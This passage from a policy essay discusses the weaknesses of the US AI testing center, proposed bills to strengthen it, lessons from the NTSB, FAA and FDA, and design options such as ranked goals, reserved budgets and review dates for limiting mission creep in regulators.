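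The US version is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the Commerce Department, and companies have voluntarily given it information about their models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a weak institution. CAISSI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and there has been no permanent head since. In August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its test reports.

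Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that the White House also planned to move three senior CAISSI officials there. Critics fear that officials could soften or bury findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, but more money would not help a bank regulator judge whether a favorable result was honest.

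Lawmakers have proposed strengthening the center. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill to give it a basis in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would place the center in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards laboratory (House Science Committee, 2026). A separate draft that month offered $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times the present budget, but would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years (Axios, *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, 2026). Under that draft, the center would write only voluntary standards, and the Commerce Secretary would choose its director (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*).

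In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a framework that includes federal testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) suggests an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies still produce the evidence for their own safety claims or choose who produces it.

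The British institute has much more money, but it is also part of a government department, and companies give it access to their models voluntarily. In 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised to make the companies' testing agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence, but no bill followed in 2025.

The US National Transportation Safety Board is a good model for testing without enforcement. It investigates crashes but cannot regulate airlines or railroads. In 1974 Congress voted to separate it from the Department of Transportation so that it could criticize the department freely. It publishes its findings, and the department must reply to its recommendations within 90 days. Regulators adopt most of them, though not always promptly. For decades the board urged railroads to install automatic train-stopping systems, but Congress did not require them until 2008,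 after a collision in California killed 25 people. CAISI lacks the board's independence and no longer routinely publishes its findings. Congress could make it independent and have it publish without giving it any power to punish.

Some people object to turning a testing center into a regulator because companies might stop being candid with it. The best evidence for this comes from aviation. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration invited pilots to report their own mistakes, but many did not trust an agency that could suspend their licenses. The next year it paid NASA, which had no power over pilots, to collect the reports confidentially, and the system still operates. The FDA is evidence on the other side, because drug companies must hand over trial results to sell a drug. A regulator can compel the information it knows to ask for, but trust matters more for problems it has not thought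 of, such as a strange result that an engineer would mention to a colleague but not to an inspector.

The SAFE AI Act would test this, because it would give CAISSI power over the companies that now cooperate with it voluntarily. The government could keep both kinds of information by letting evaluators inside companies enforce the law and having a separate body, with no power to punish, collect confidential reports. That would be expensive, and the separate body might learn of a danger it could not reveal in time.

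### Limiting mission creep in an existing agency

Even if Congress creates an AI agency, banks, hospitals and employers will keep their current regulators, many of which will have AI duties. Lawmakers can limit how far these duties spread.

| Design | Problem it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit statute | Officials reading a new task into an old law | Slow to pass and to update; risky for the Fed |
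| Ranked goals | Officials choosing for themselves which duty comes first | Lower goals may get little attention |
| Separate unit and budget | One duty taking staff from another | Less cooperation between teams |
| Published tests of success | Lawmakers rewarding only what they can count | Expensive, and officials may work to the test |
| Date for legislative review | Powers that outlast the reason for them | Uncertainty, and another chance for lobbying |

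An explicit statute helps only if its wording is narrow. A law allowing a bank supervisor to examine "AI systems that supervised firms use" leaves little room for mission creep, while one allowing "reasonable measures against dangerous AI" leaves a lot. The narrow version will miss some dangers, so lawmakers have to be willing to amend it.

Ranking an agency's goals settles conflicts that officials would otherwise settle privately. A data protection authority, for example, might have to protect personal data first and help developers test for bias only where that didn't harm privacy. But a ranking works only when the two goals openly conflict. It doesn't settle how a manager should divide 100 staff between them, and most neglect comes from such decisions.

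A separate budget protects AI staffing directly. In the earlier example of a regulator with 100 staff, rewards for settling complaints drew people away from AI. If the legislature had reserved 50 posts for AI, this could not have happened. But a fixed division can do harm where the two duties help each other. If the AI team relies on complaint staff to find problems, reserving too many posts for AI leaves too few people to find them.

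Published tests of success are hard to design for an agency that prevents accidents, because the accidents it prevents are hard to count. Airport security had this problem, since the number of bottles confiscated doesn't measure how well screeners find bombs. So in 2015, US government inspectors posed as passengers and tried to smuggle weapons and fake explosives past screeners. The screeners missed the items in 67 of 70 attempts, and the screening agency's acting head lost the post. An AI regulator could be tested the same way if an outside team submitted systems with hidden faults and published how many the regulator caught. The team would have to change the faults each year, or officials would learn to look for last year's.

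A review date also makes it harder for a president to keep a power. Ordinarily, the president can veto a repeal, but if the power expires in 2032, keeping it takes a majority in both chambers. This answers Gorsuch's worry that presidents will hold on to broad powers that Congress meant for independent agencies. However, lawmakers can ignore the date. The authorization for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, expired in 2013, and Congress kept funding the agency for more than a decade without renewing the authorization. For a deadline to force a review, the law would have to end the agency's AI powers on that day. Because that might be in the middle of an investigation, Congress could let open cases continue while barring new ones.
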